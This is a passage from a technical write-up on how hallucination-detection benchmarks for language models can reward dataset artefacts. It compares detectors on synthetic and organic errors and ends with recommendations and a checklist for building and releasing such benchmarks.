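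| F1 | Summaries | Conversations | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on synthetic errors | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Trained on synthetic, tested on organic | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Trained and tested on organic errors | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Mean log-probability, tested on organic | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Flagging every organic response | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Classifiers trained on organic errors reached 0.88 on conversations and 0.87 on restaurants, so the organic errors there were clearly detectable. Classifiers trained on synthetic errors did worse than flagging everything. The summaries are less informative, because training on organic errors didn't help there either. People agreed on the summaries with an F1 of 0.71, so inconsistent labels explain only part of the difficulty.

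The synthetic-trained classifiers may still have ranked the organic responses fairly well but used a badly placed threshold. F1 can't distinguish poor ranking from a badly placed threshold, which is why the third step above also includes AUROC.

### The same classifier on three datasets

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B separately on three datasets to recognize hallucinations from the text of the source, question and answer. The datasets were HaluEval's question-answering part, RAGTruth's answers and their own TRIVIA+, which contains answers that three models wrote from source documents. People labelled RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, and the errors in both are organic.

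The classifier's F1 was 99.6% on HaluEval, 67.1% on RAGTruth and 66.3% on TRIVIA+. (These figures come from the paper's results table. A figure caption gives 66% to 69% for the organic datasets.) The team trained and tested the classifier within each dataset and chose the threshold on the test data, so the scores measure how easily a classifier can learn to separate each dataset's labels, not how well it transfers to other datasets.

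Part of the drop occurs because F1 depends on the share of answers that are hallucinated. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that this share was only about 18% in RAGTruth's test set. The fourth row of the table shows the estimated F1 if half the answers in each dataset were hallucinated and the true-positive and false-positive rates stayed the same. The last row is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which judged the answers without training on these datasets.

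| | HaluEval | RAGTruth answers | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share hallucinated | 50% | 18% | 35% |
| F1 of flagging everything | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| F1 of the fine-tuned classifier | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| The same, if half were hallucinated | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| AUROC of the fine-tuned classifier | 0.999 | 0.871 | 0.777 |
| AUROC of the untrained judge | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.766 |

This adjustment removes about a third of the fall in F1 between HaluEval and RAGTruth. The rest reflects a real drop in detection performance, which also appears in the AUROCs.

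The untrained judge scored no higher on HaluEval than on RAGTruth. Only the classifier trained on HaluEval's labels scored nearly perfectly on it. The classifier's AUROC exceeded the judge's by 0.18 on HaluEval, 0.05 on RAGTruth and 0.01 on TRIVIA+. An artefact that a classifier can learn explains this variation well. The judge gave only yes-or-no verdicts, which lowers its AUROC somewhat on every dataset, but that can't easily explain why the gap varies so much.

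Even the 0.871 may be inflated, because a classifier that reads the text could learn to recognize which model wrote it. Ranking RAGTruth's answers only by the overall error rate of the model that wrote each one would give an AUROC of about 0.73.

TRIVIA+ is also hard for reasons unrelated to artefacts. Its sources average 9,300 characters, compared with 344 in HaluEval, and the classifier's F1 fell from 0.725 for sources under 1,000 characters to 0.504 for those over 5,000. But 0.725 is still far below 0.996, so source length doesn't explain most of the gap. The labels are also uncertain, because when three people labelled the same answer, their agreement beyond chance was only 0.46, where 1 is perfect.

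### When transfer fails between two organic datasets

Poor transfer doesn't prove that the first dataset had deliberate errors with telltale wording, because it also happens when neither dataset has any. Dubanowska and colleagues trained classifiers on Llama-2-7B's activations for RAGTruth and tested them on the model's answers to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.51 on SQuAD when trained on RAGTruth and 0.69 when trained on SQuAD, so there was a signal in SQuAD that the classifier trained on RAGTruth had not learned. In the other direction, a classifier trained on SQuAD scored 0.51 on RAGTruth's question-answering responses, compared with 0.69 for one trained on RAGTruth.

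Even methods without a trained classifier can depend on the dataset used to tune them. ReDeEP requires a researcher to choose settings, such as which parts of the network to read. On Dolly, another set of labelled responses based on supplied material, it scored 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth. On RAGTruth, it scored 0.75 with settings tuned on RAGTruth and 0.72 with settings tuned on Dolly. This smaller drop may understate the harm, because flagging every data-to-text response would already give 0.71 for that model. A pooled RAGTruth score can therefore stay high even if the detector loses most of its ability to find errors.

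These detectors use internal states, so the figures don't carry over to perplexity. The comparison still shows how much can differ between two datasets. People labelled RAGTruth by looking for unsupported statements, while a judging model labelled the SQuAD answers by comparing them with reference answers. SQuAD's answers are also short, and its questions have nothing like RAGTruth's restaurant descriptions. A classifier that had learned to recognize those descriptions would fail on SQuAD, but so might one that had learned a real sign of unsupported text, if that sign looks different in a short answer.

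In CH-Wang and colleagues' data, classifiers scored lower on a task they weren't trained on, even though the same annotators had labelled all the data. Classifiers trained on organic errors in restaurant descriptions had an F1 of 0.80 on conversations, compared with 0.88 for classifiers trained on conversations. Classifiers trained on conversations had an F1 of 0.75 on restaurant descriptions, compared with 0.87 for those trained on restaurant descriptions. Both transferred scores are only about 0.02 higher than the F1 from flagging every response.

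A fair test of an artefact therefore keeps the task, the answer format and the definition of an error the same, and changes only how the errors arose. If that isn't possible, a detector that had no chance to learn the artefact can help show how much harder the new dataset is in general, as the untrained judge did for HaluEval and RAGTruth.

### A detector that did transfer

Training on synthetic errors can work. For *HalluPeer*, Lin and colleagues had a language model insert errors into reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and trained Qwen3-32B on the results. They then tested it on authentic reviews from another conference, NeurIPS. Two experts had compared 1,161 of these reviews with the papers under review, without seeing any detector's output, and found errors in 20.

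| Detector | Faulty reviews found, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on inserted errors | 20 | 252 | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, no extra training | 19 | 337 | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, no extra training | 20 | 376 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no extra training | 17 | 3 | 85% |

The trained detector flagged 272 reviews, including all 20 that contained an error and 252 of the 1,141 that did not, a false-positive rate of 22.1%. Its precision was 7.4% (20/272), so an editor would have to check about 14 flagged reviews to find one with an error.

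The low precision is mostly due to how rare the errors were. On synthetic NeurIPS reviews, half of them faulty, the same kind of detector had a precision of 87%, a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of about 13%. If only 1.7% of those reviews had been faulty, the same recall and false-positive rate would have given a precision of about 10%. The rest of the loss comes from the rise in the false-positive rate from 13% to 22%. A random sample of 272 reviews would have contained about five faulty ones, so the detector clearly learned something that carries over.

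It is less clear how much the synthetic errors contributed, because the same model found 19 of the 20 faulty reviews without the extra training. The training's measurable benefit was 85 fewer false alarms. With such a small sample, finding all 20 is also compatible with a true recall as low as 83%. People wrote these reviews, so the test covers real errors but not errors that a language model made itself.

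### What likelihood scores achieve on a model's own responses

A plain likelihood score has no training data from which to learn artefacts, so the useful test is how well it ranks a model's own right and wrong answers. The widest set of results comes from OpenHalDet, in which Li and colleagues had four open models respond to prompts from 17 datasets. GPT-4o-mini used each dataset's reference answers to label the responses as correct, hallucinated or refusals, and the team dropped the refusals. The table gives the AUROC of perplexity when each model scores its own responses.

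| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (8 datasets) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| RAGTruth's prompts | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| News summaries | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| School mathematics (2 datasets) | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Applying theorems | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Writing programs (2 datasets) | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
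| Calling software tools | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Multilingual multiple choice | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

For question answering, AUROC ranges from 0.67 to 0.76. If the scores are roughly normal, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the correct answers would catch 25% to 39% of the wrong ones. That is useful for deciding which answers to check first but far too weak to certify an answer as correct. Errors in news summaries are harder to detect, perhaps because an unsupported detail can be as fluent as a supported one.

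More elaborate probability scores didn't reliably do better. The next table compares several on question answering. Length-normalized entropy averages the uncertainty over five sampled answers. Self-evaluation shows the model its own answer and uses the probability the model assigns to the verdict "false". The table also includes SAPLMA, which uses internal activations, for comparison.

| AUROC, question answering | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
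|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| SAPLMA (trained on each dataset) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Semantic entropy scored below perplexity for all four models, but above it in both judge-labelled comparisons from *The Illusion of Progress*. Five samples may be too few for semantic entropy. SAPLMA had the highest score or close to it, but it was trained on labelled answers from the same dataset and could have learned which types of question a model gets wrong.

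There are a few reasons to treat these numbers as approximate:

- None of the more than 500 AUROCs in the main results table is below 0.50, though many are close to it. Chance alone should have put some below. The team may have reversed a score's direction wherever that helped, in which case a 0.54 might really be a 0.46.
- For Qwen3-8B, perplexity and length-normalized entropy have identical scores to two decimal places in four of the eight task groups, which looks like a copying error.
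- The main results don't include answer length as a baseline. Length alone can reach 0.6 to 0.7 on a model's own answers, even with a judge's labels.
- A judging model can be much less accurate on long sources than on short factual questions. On TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues found that a judge's labels matched the human ones for only 75% of the answers.

Random mistakes by the judge would make the values in the table too low, while a bias in the judge towards predictable text would make them too high.

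CH-Wang and colleagues' human-labelled data offer a check that doesn't depend on a judging model. On conversations, mean log-probability had an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.78 for flagging every response. When most responses are hallucinated, a detector can have real ability and still barely beat that baseline. If scores are normally distributed and 64% of responses are hallucinated, even a detector with an AUROC of 0.65 can't noticeably beat an F1 of 0.78, and reaching 0.81 takes an AUROC of about 0.78. The same calculation gives an AUROC of about 0.73 for the restaurant descriptions and 0.68 for the summaries. These conversions are very rough, since a small change in F1 moves them a lot and the conversation test set had only about 185 replies, but they fall in the same range as OpenHalDet's results.

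### Why *PARALLAX* found almost no signal

In *PARALLAX*, mean log-probability scored between 0.48 and 0.56 on six datasets, far below most of these results. Mean log-probability ranks responses exactly as perplexity does, so the choice of formula doesn't explain the gap. RAGTruth allows the closest comparison because three studies used its prompts.

| Study | Whose responses | Labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
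| *PARALLAX*, Llama-3.3-70B | Supplied by other models | People | 0.52 |
| Ansari and Agrahari, average of four models | Supplied by other models | People | 0.58 |
| OpenHalDet, four models | The scoring model's own | GPT-4o-mini | 0.62 to 0.74 |

The scores are higher when the model is tested on its own responses. Llama-2-7B may make a mistake because a fact or passage is difficult for it, but the same material may not be difficult for Llama-3.3-70B. Differences in style between the six models that wrote RAGTruth's responses also make any remaining signal harder to detect.

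The labels changed too, so the table can't prove that authorship is the cause. The tasks may also differ, since *PARALLAX* seems to have left out the data-to-text prompts. Scoring the same human-labelled responses with both the model that wrote them and a substitute would settle the question. Quevedo and colleagues ran a similar test on HELM and the substitute did slightly better, so detection doesn't always work better when a model scores its own responses.

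On HaluEval, too, perplexity did better when models answered the questions themselves, scoring about 0.65 in Deng and colleagues' tests. So near-chance results on supplied answers, like near-perfect ones, are a poor guide to how well a model's probabilities reveal its own mistakes.

### Confident errors

A likelihood-based detector would miss some errors however carefully the benchmark was built. These errors occur when a model learns a pattern that usually gives the right answer and applies it to an exception.

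For example, the capital of most countries is also the largest city. A model that can't recall a country's capital can answer with the largest city, and if it has learned how often that is correct, it will assign that city about that probability. In the table, the remaining probability goes to one other city.

| How often the pattern held in training | Probability of the guess | Wrong guesses per 100 | Entropy over the two answers | Chance that five samples all repeat the guess |
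|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 40 | 0.67 | 8% |
| 80% | 0.80 | 20 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 95% | 0.95 | 5 | 0.20 | 77% |

Within each row, right and wrong guesses get the same probability and entropy, so a detector that uses either has an AUROC of 0.5 among the guesses. As the pattern becomes more reliable, the errors become rarer but harder to distinguish from facts the model knows. In the last row, a wrong guess is as probable as many facts that the model has memorized correctly. A better model makes fewer of these errors only if it learns the exceptions to the pattern.

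Perplexity and semantic entropy both measure how consistently a model would give an answer. They detect errors to the extent that the model's wrong answers are less consistent than its right ones, which is often but not necessarily the case.

This puts a ceiling on AUROC. Let $c$ be the share of errors whose scores are distributed just like those of correct answers, and suppose that the detector separates all the other errors perfectly. A confident error then outranks a correct answer half the time, and

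$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\max} = (1-c) + \frac{c}{2} = 1 - \frac{c}{2}$$

Simhi and colleagues found that between 9% and 43% of the errors in their experiments came with high certainty. If those errors were indistinguishable from correct answers, the ceiling would lie between 0.955 and 0.785. Their experiments used questions that the model could answer when asked directly, so the share $c$ may be different in everyday use. A benchmark about popular misconceptions has a larger $c$ than one about obscure dates, so the same detector will score lower on it even if neither benchmark has an artefact.

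A good detector also changes the mix of errors that remain. If a model makes 100 errors, 40 of them confident, and a detector catches 50 of the other 60, then 40 of the remaining 50 are confident. The model will usually repeat a confident error when asked again, so finding these errors takes outside evidence, such as a source document or a search.

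## Building a benchmark that does not reward the artefact

Keeping an artefact out of a dataset is easier than correcting for it afterwards. The label can leak through any decision the benchmark's builder makes about where the responses come from, who labels them, which ones to keep, how to balance them or what to publish.

### Where the responses come from

Belikova and Rykov sort benchmarks by provenance, meaning how the errors got into the data.

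| Provenance | How the errors arise | Examples | What a score is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Models respond as they would in use, and someone labels the responses afterwards | RAGTruth | Predicting performance on the same task and models | The builder can't control how many errors there are, or of what kind |
| Semi-natural | Models make the errors themselves, under conditions the builder chose to cause more of them | PsiloQA, HaluEval-Wild | Stress tests under those conditions | Some kinds of error are far too common |
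| Synthetic | The builder writes or inserts the errors | HaluEval, HADES | Covering chosen types of error in chosen numbers | The score may depend on how the builder made them |

Semi-natural data comes from prompts that were altered or chosen to make errors more likely, but it is easy to mistake for natural data because a model wrote every response. PsiloQA withheld the passage needed to answer each question, and HaluEval-Wild picked real user requests that were likely to make models fail. A model without the passage has to guess, so a likelihood-based detector could do better on PsiloQA than on a model's everyday mistakes.

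Results also depend on which models write and score the responses. *Chainpoll* reports that perplexity detected errors well on SummEval, a set of news summaries by older models, but only because a much stronger model computed the perplexity. It no longer worked well when a single strong model both wrote and scored the responses. SummEval's errors were also out of date by 2023. GPT-4 found hallucinations in 20% of its summaries, but in only 3% of ChatGPT's summaries of the same articles.

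To test likelihood-based detectors, a benchmark builder should therefore use models that people currently use, and save the log-probability of every token as the model writes it. Otherwise, once a company withdraws the model, the builder can only score its responses with a substitute model.

### Seven criteria and a benchmark that meets them

Chen and colleagues list seven properties a hallucination benchmark should have. None of the 23 benchmarks they reviewed had all seven, so they built TRIVIA+, in which models answer questions from supplied documents.

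| Criterion | How TRIVIA+ meets it |
|---|---|
| Organic hallucinations | Three models answered the questions normally |
| Test labels checked by people | Trained annotators labelled every sentence, with up to six labels each |
| Long sources that make errors hard to spot | The longest source has 94,000 characters |
| Training labels with realistic mistakes | Four extra sets of noisy labels come with the data |
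| Different types of hallucination | Separate labels for claims that the source contradicts and claims that it doesn't mention |
| Several models | Gemma-7B, Mixtral 8x7B and a commercial model |
| Several domains | Questions from five datasets, including trivia, web searches and COVID-19 research |

They consider the first two criteria essential, and these rule out the worst problems of HaluEval and word-overlap labels. But a benchmark can meet all seven and still leak its labels, because none of them requires a blind baseline or similar error rates across groups.

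TRIVIA+ also has a drawback specific to likelihood-based detectors. Chen and colleagues can't name the commercial model that generated 1,006 of the 3,224 responses, for legal reasons. Nobody outside the team can compute that model's probabilities, so for almost a third of the data these detectors have to use another model's probabilities instead.

### Who labels the responses

Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators for TRIVIA+. By the end of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. For the first third of the data, two people labelled each sentence. If there was no clear majority, the team added two more annotators, and then another two if there still wasn't one. The team then removed the least reliable annotators and had three people label each of the remaining responses.

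A response counts as hallucinated if even one of its sentences does. This rule is reasonable, but it makes labelling mistakes more common in long responses. If annotators wrongly rejected 5% of supported sentences, they would reject 5% of faithful one-sentence responses and 26% of faithful six-sentence ones ($1 - 0.95^6$). A detector that flags long responses would get credit for many of these mistakes. One remedy is to recheck every response in which annotators rejected only one sentence. Another is to publish the sentence labels, as Chen and colleagues plan to do, so that others can try different rules.

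Labelling answers with a language model is cheaper than paying people, but can produce badly misleading scores. Chen and colleagues also had a language model label TRIVIA+, and tested detectors against those labels. One detector was apparently the same model with three labelled examples added to its prompt. Its F1 was 0.93 against the model's labels but 0.69 against the human ones, because the detector and the labelling model made mostly the same mistakes.

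### Which questions to keep

If 5% of a model's responses contain an error, finding 500 errors means labelling 10,000 responses. To save effort, Chen and colleagues first had the commercial model answer the questions and compared its answers with the datasets' reference answers. They kept only the questions whose answers had a ROUGE score below 0.1, and had the other two models answer them too. This selection makes TRIVIA+ semi-natural by Belikova and Rykov's definition, although its errors are organic.

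Chen and colleagues don't say which version of ROUGE they used. If it was ROUGE-L F1, an answer of $n$ words that contains a one-word reference scores $2/(n+1)$, which is below 0.1 only if $n$ is at least 20. A wrong answer that shares no words with the reference scores 0 at any length. The filter would therefore keep wrong answers of every length but drop short correct ones.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 10% of them wrong, and length has nothing to do with correctness.

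| | Correct, before | Wrong, before | Correct, after | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 450 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 25 words | 450 | 50 | 450 | 50 |

The filter raises the share of wrong answers from 10% to 18%, as intended. But every short answer that remains is wrong, so a rule that flags short answers now has an AUROC of 0.75, up from 0.5. This artefact is the reverse of the usual one, in which the wrong answers are longer.

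In TRIVIA+, the filter's effect on wording may matter more than its effect on length. The published breakdown implies that overlap with the reference was below 0.01 for nearly nine tenths of the test set, and even a 100-word answer that contained a one-word reference would exceed that. Most of the correct answers that passed the filter must therefore express the fact in different words, such as "twelve" for "12", or not give it at all. A reply such as "The article doesn't say" has no overlap with the reference, and annotators would probably count it as faithful. Models word such replies similarly each time, so the replies should have low perplexity. If many of them ended up in the correct class, perplexity would look like a better detector than it is. The annotators marked responses that declined to answer, so the team could check this by reporting those responses separately.

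The filter also removes errors that overlap heavily with the reference, such as "23 episodes" for "24 episodes". Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the filter doesn't favour easily detected errors. They compared answers with an overlap below 0.01 to answers with an overlap between 0.01 and 0.1, and found that AUROC differed by at most 0.05 for each of three detectors. Both groups had passed the filter, so the comparison doesn't show how well the detectors would do on the answers the filter removed.

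It is also unclear which models' answers the team compared with the references when filtering. The main text says only the commercial model's, while an appendix says each model's. If the appendix is right, any bias affects all three models' responses, not just a third of the data.

A safer way to save effort is to sample low-overlap answers more heavily without excluding the rest. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 2,000 have low overlap and a 30% error rate, and 8,000 have high overlap and a 2% error rate. Labelling 1,000 from each group would find about 320 errors, compared with about 150 in a random sample of 2,000. Each labelled low-overlap answer then represents 2 answers and each high-overlap one represents 8, so weighting them by these numbers gives estimates for the whole set. These estimates can be less precise, because about 20 labelled errors represent all 160 in the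 high-overlap group.

### Balancing the groups

TRIVIA+'s error rate depends strongly on where the question came from.

| Source dataset | Responses | Hallucinated | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-QA | 139 | 14% | 10% to 21% |
| MS MARCO | 763 | 18% | 16% to 21% |
| Natural Questions | 674 | 29% | 26% to 33% |
| TriviaQA | 309 | 32% | 27% to 37% |
| DROP | 1,339 | 50% | 47% to 53% |

Ranking the responses by the error rate of their source dataset alone gives an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.78 for the classifier that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on TRIVIA+. DROP's questions require counting or arithmetic, so a detector could recognize many of them by the numbers in the answers. Ranking by model alone gives an AUROC of 0.62. The commercial model hallucinated in 18% of its responses, Gemma in 41% and Mixtral in 43%.

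Chen and colleagues publish these rates with intervals, which makes the calculation possible. A benchmark builder could go further and keep equal numbers of correct and hallucinated responses from each source. In TRIVIA+, this would leave 2,246 of the 3,224 responses and reduce the AUROC of predicting hallucination from the source alone to 0.5. The numbers would also have to be equal for every combination of source and model, since balancing one doesn't balance the other.

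Discarding data in this way makes most sense for a training set, because a classifier will otherwise learn which sources have more errors. For a test set, keeping every response and publishing a stratified AUROC is usually better, because this removes the same cue without losing data or hiding the natural error rates.

### The case for writing errors on purpose

In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks should use synthetic errors because natural ones are rare, unpredictable, different in every model and expensive to label. Inserted errors come with labels, including their exact position and the correct version. The builder can also insert new ones if models may have seen the old ones in training.

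HaluCheck is a benchmark of almost 43,000 pairs of correct and altered texts in English and Chinese. Some are factual passages and answers, and others are records of AI agents using tools. Three models from different companies (Qwen, GLM and Llama) inserted the errors, to avoid relying on one model's habits. All three then rated every result, and the benchmark includes only those that all three rated highly. When people checked 100 examples from each part, about 98% of the changes to factual texts were valid errors, but only 84% of the changes to the Chinese agent records were.

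Qiu and colleagues also measured average perplexity under another Qwen model. It was 16.74 for the altered texts and 16.67 for the originals in Chinese, and 12.14 and 11.05 in English. They conclude that the changes left no visibly unnatural traces. The Chinese figures are reassuring, but the English ones differ by about 10%, and an average doesn't show how well perplexity separates the two classes. Qiu and colleagues could have shown this by reporting perplexity's AUROC, both for the altered texts and for harmless edits by the same three models.

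They do have evidence that HaluCheck is useful for comparing models. They asked 14 language models to find errors in HaluCheck and in separate sets of natural hallucinations. The models' accuracy on the two correlated at 0.95 for English text and 0.87 for Chinese, but only 0.17 for English agent records. None of the 14 models had trained on HaluCheck, so they could not have learned its artefacts.

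Trained detectors did have that chance. When Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models on HaluCheck, both improved on its test set. On other benchmarks, they improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and agent records. Synthetic data can therefore be good enough for ranking general-purpose models but still give misleading results for a detector trained on it.

### Writing both classes in the same way

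HaluCheck gives its two classes the same treatment only in part. For its question-answering part, one model writes both the correct and the false answer, though the prompt tells it which one should be false. In the Wikipedia part, the correct texts are original passages and only the false ones have been through a language model. A stricter procedure looks like this:

1. Take a question with a verified answer, and choose a false answer of the same type, such as another city or another year.
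2. Give both answers to the same model in separate conversations with the same instruction, for example to state in one sentence of 8 to 15 words that this is the answer to the question. The instruction shouldn't mention whether the answer is true.
3. Check both sentences. If the model corrected the false answer, refused or added a warning, drop the pair.
4. Apply every later filter to whole pairs. If a sentence fails a test for fluency, its partner goes too.

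The false answers shouldn't be recognizable as a group either. Crossing the answers to two questions takes care of this.

| | … of Australia | … of New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital … | True | False |
| Wellington is the capital … | False | True |

Every city and every country appears once in a true statement and once in a false one, so counting words can't reveal the label. The method also fixes the leak in True-False, where "solid" appeared mostly in true statements about the elements. In a table of 80 solids and 20 gases, the builder would pair each gas with one solid and leave out the other 60.

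Crossing can still produce absurd statements if the two subjects have little in common. A false answer should be one that a model might plausibly give.

### Choosing false statements by perplexity

Servedio and colleagues use the model under test to choose plausible false statements. They start from the tables behind True-False and proceed as follows for each true statement:

1. Put every value that the property takes in the table into the sentence. The results form the candidate set $C$, which includes the true statement.
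2. Compute the perplexity $PP$ of each candidate under the model.
3. Rank the candidates from lowest to highest perplexity. If the true statement isn't among the first $\alpha|C|$, discard this fact, on the assumption that the model doesn't know it.
4. Keep the false candidates whose perplexity is below $(1+\beta)\,PP(\text{true})$. These form $C^{\star}$.
5. Rescale the perplexities so that the lowest in $C$ becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Give each candidate in $C^{\star}$ the weight $e^{-x}$, where $x$ is its rescaled perplexity, and divide by the sum of the weights to get probabilities.
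6. Keep the ten most probable candidates, then the smallest group of these whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9, and draw one at random.

They set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.1. With four candidates, $\alpha|C|$ would then be 0.4 and no fact could qualify, so the example below uses $\alpha = 0.5$. The perplexities are invented.

| Candidate | Perplexity | In $C^{\star}$? | Rescaled perplexity | Weight | Probability |
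|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graz is a city in Germany. | 11 | Yes | 0.0 | 1.00 | 55% |
| Graz is a city in Austria. (true) | 12 | – | – | – | – |
| Graz is a city in Switzerland. | 13 | Yes | 0.2 | 0.82 | 45% |
| Graz is a city in Peru. | 21 | No | – | – | – |

The true statement ranks second and $\alpha|C|$ is 2, so the method keeps the fact. The limit for false candidates is 1.1 × 12 = 13.2, which excludes Peru. Both remaining candidates, Germany and Switzerland, are needed to reach 0.9, so the method draws one of the two.

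The procedure discards a lot of data. For Llama-2-7B, it produced 1,570 statements on five topics, only 116 of them about animals, compared with 5,472 statements in the original dataset.

Servedio and colleagues then tested the activation classifier SAPLMA. They also built a dataset from the models' own answers. Each model answered questions from TriviaQA ten times each, and GPT-4o mini compared the answers with the references. They kept the questions that the model got right about half the time, so that they could compare right and wrong answers to the same question. The table gives the classifier's accuracy at one layer of each model. Chance is about 50%.

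| Tested on | Trained on | Llama-2-7B | OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original True-False, same five topics | Original True-False | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Statements chosen by perplexity | Original True-False | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Statements chosen by perplexity | Statements chosen by perplexity | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| The model's own answers | The model's own answers | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Making the false statements more plausible lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 points, so implausible statements explain some of the original score but not most of it. Performance fell much further on the models' own answers. Those questions are unusually hard (the model was right on only about half its attempts), so 0.59 may underestimate how well SAPLMA would do on everyday answers.

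### Checking whether truth and probability are still linked

Choosing statements by perplexity can create its own artefact. If a property has ten possible values, $\alpha|C|$ is 1, so the true statement must have the lowest perplexity of any candidate. Every false statement is then less probable than its true partner, by a small but completely consistent margin. If the property has 200 values, the true statement can rank as low as 20th. When it does, 19 false candidates are more probable, and the method will often choose one of them.

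Within the same dataset, true statements can therefore be more probable than false ones for one property and less probable for another. Servedio and colleagues found that their false statements often had lower perplexity than the true ones, but they compared only averages. They also noticed that the models gave higher probability to certain values whatever the subject. If those values recur in false statements, word counts will partly predict the label.

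Several checks can detect these problems:

- For each property, compute the share of pairs in which the false statement has the higher perplexity. If it is far from 50%, choose pairs so that the false statement is the more probable one in half of them.
- Compute perplexity's AUROC over the whole set, as well as the AUROC of a bag-of-words classifier.
- Test the detector on the discarded facts too, and report the result separately. Otherwise the set has no true statements that the model finds improbable, and a detector that merely flags improbable text will make few false alarms.

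Balancing the pairs this way, like matching on perplexity, makes the set unsuitable for judging perplexity itself. To test a likelihood-based detector, the builder should choose plausible substitutes another way, such as by having people pick them.

### When a blind baseline scores high

If a blind baseline still does well on the finished data, the builder can rewrite the responses, filter them or make a narrower claim. Rewriting helps with differences in style but not in content.

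Filtering is quicker, but the obvious way to do it can reverse the artefact instead of removing it. If false answers tend to be long and the builder discards every answer that a length baseline classifies correctly, only short false answers and long true ones remain, so length still predicts the label.

| | Original | After discarding what the baseline gets right | After keeping 20 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
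| Correct and short | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Correct and long | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| False and short | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| False and long | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| AUROC of length | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Discarding the easy answers reverses the cue, so a detector that flags short answers would now get a perfect score of 1. A similar reversal may have happened in HADES, whose builders dropped the edits that a detector could easily classify. Keeping equal numbers from each group removes the cue but means discarding 120 answers. After any filtering, the builder should retrain all the baselines from scratch on the remaining examples. The filter also shouldn't use the model whose probabilities the detector will use, or the remaining examples will be the ones on which that model fails.

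If neither approach works, the builder can still publish the data with a narrower claim. For HaluEval's question-answering part, an accurate claim would be that a detector separates ChatGPT's deliberate errors from HotpotQA's reference answers. Scores on such data belong in a separate column and not in the overall average.

A low baseline score also needs careful interpretation. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look for hallucinated citations, treats a cue as a usable shortcut if a simple classifier beats always guessing the more common label by 5 percentage points. Its classifier, which saw only the title's length, the number of authors and the year, beat that guess by 4.6 points. *HALLMARK* also compared synthetic and real errors on these features and found no significant difference for six of nine error types. But it had only about 5 to 20 real examples of each type, and with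 10 examples its test would miss most differences smaller than about 40 percentage points. *HALLMARK* rightly warns that these results don't show that the two kinds of error are equivalent.

A stricter rule sets a limit in advance, such as an AUROC of 0.55, and requires the baseline's whole confidence interval to be below it. With 500 responses in each class, the margin of error is about ±0.04, so a baseline at 0.51 would just pass. With 100 in each class, it is about ±0.08, and even a baseline at exactly 0.50 would fail.

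### A release checklist

1. **A record for every response.** It should name the source of the question, the model or person who wrote the response, the exact prompt and settings, any edits, and the response's partner if it has one. HaluCheck keeps the original text, the changed text, the position and the type of each error.
2. **The writing model's token log-probabilities**, so that others can test likelihood-based detectors without a substitute.
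3. **Every annotator's label**, with the agreement between annotators and the rule that turned their labels into one.
4. **The selection steps**, including what each filter removed, and the sampling weights.
5. **Blind-baseline scores for each part of the data**, with the code and the split into training and test sets. Hussain and Kantarcioglu print a text-only control next to the detectors for each dataset, and this is a good format even though their particular control has problems.
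6. **Counts and error rates for every task, source and model**, with confidence intervals, and detector scores within each group as well as overall.
7. **An organic test set**, even if the training data are synthetic. It should use the same task, answer format and definition of an error. With 100 hallucinated and 400 correct responses, the margin of error for an AUROC near 0.5 is about ±0.06. If a model makes errors in 5% of its responses, finding 100 of them means labelling about 2,000.
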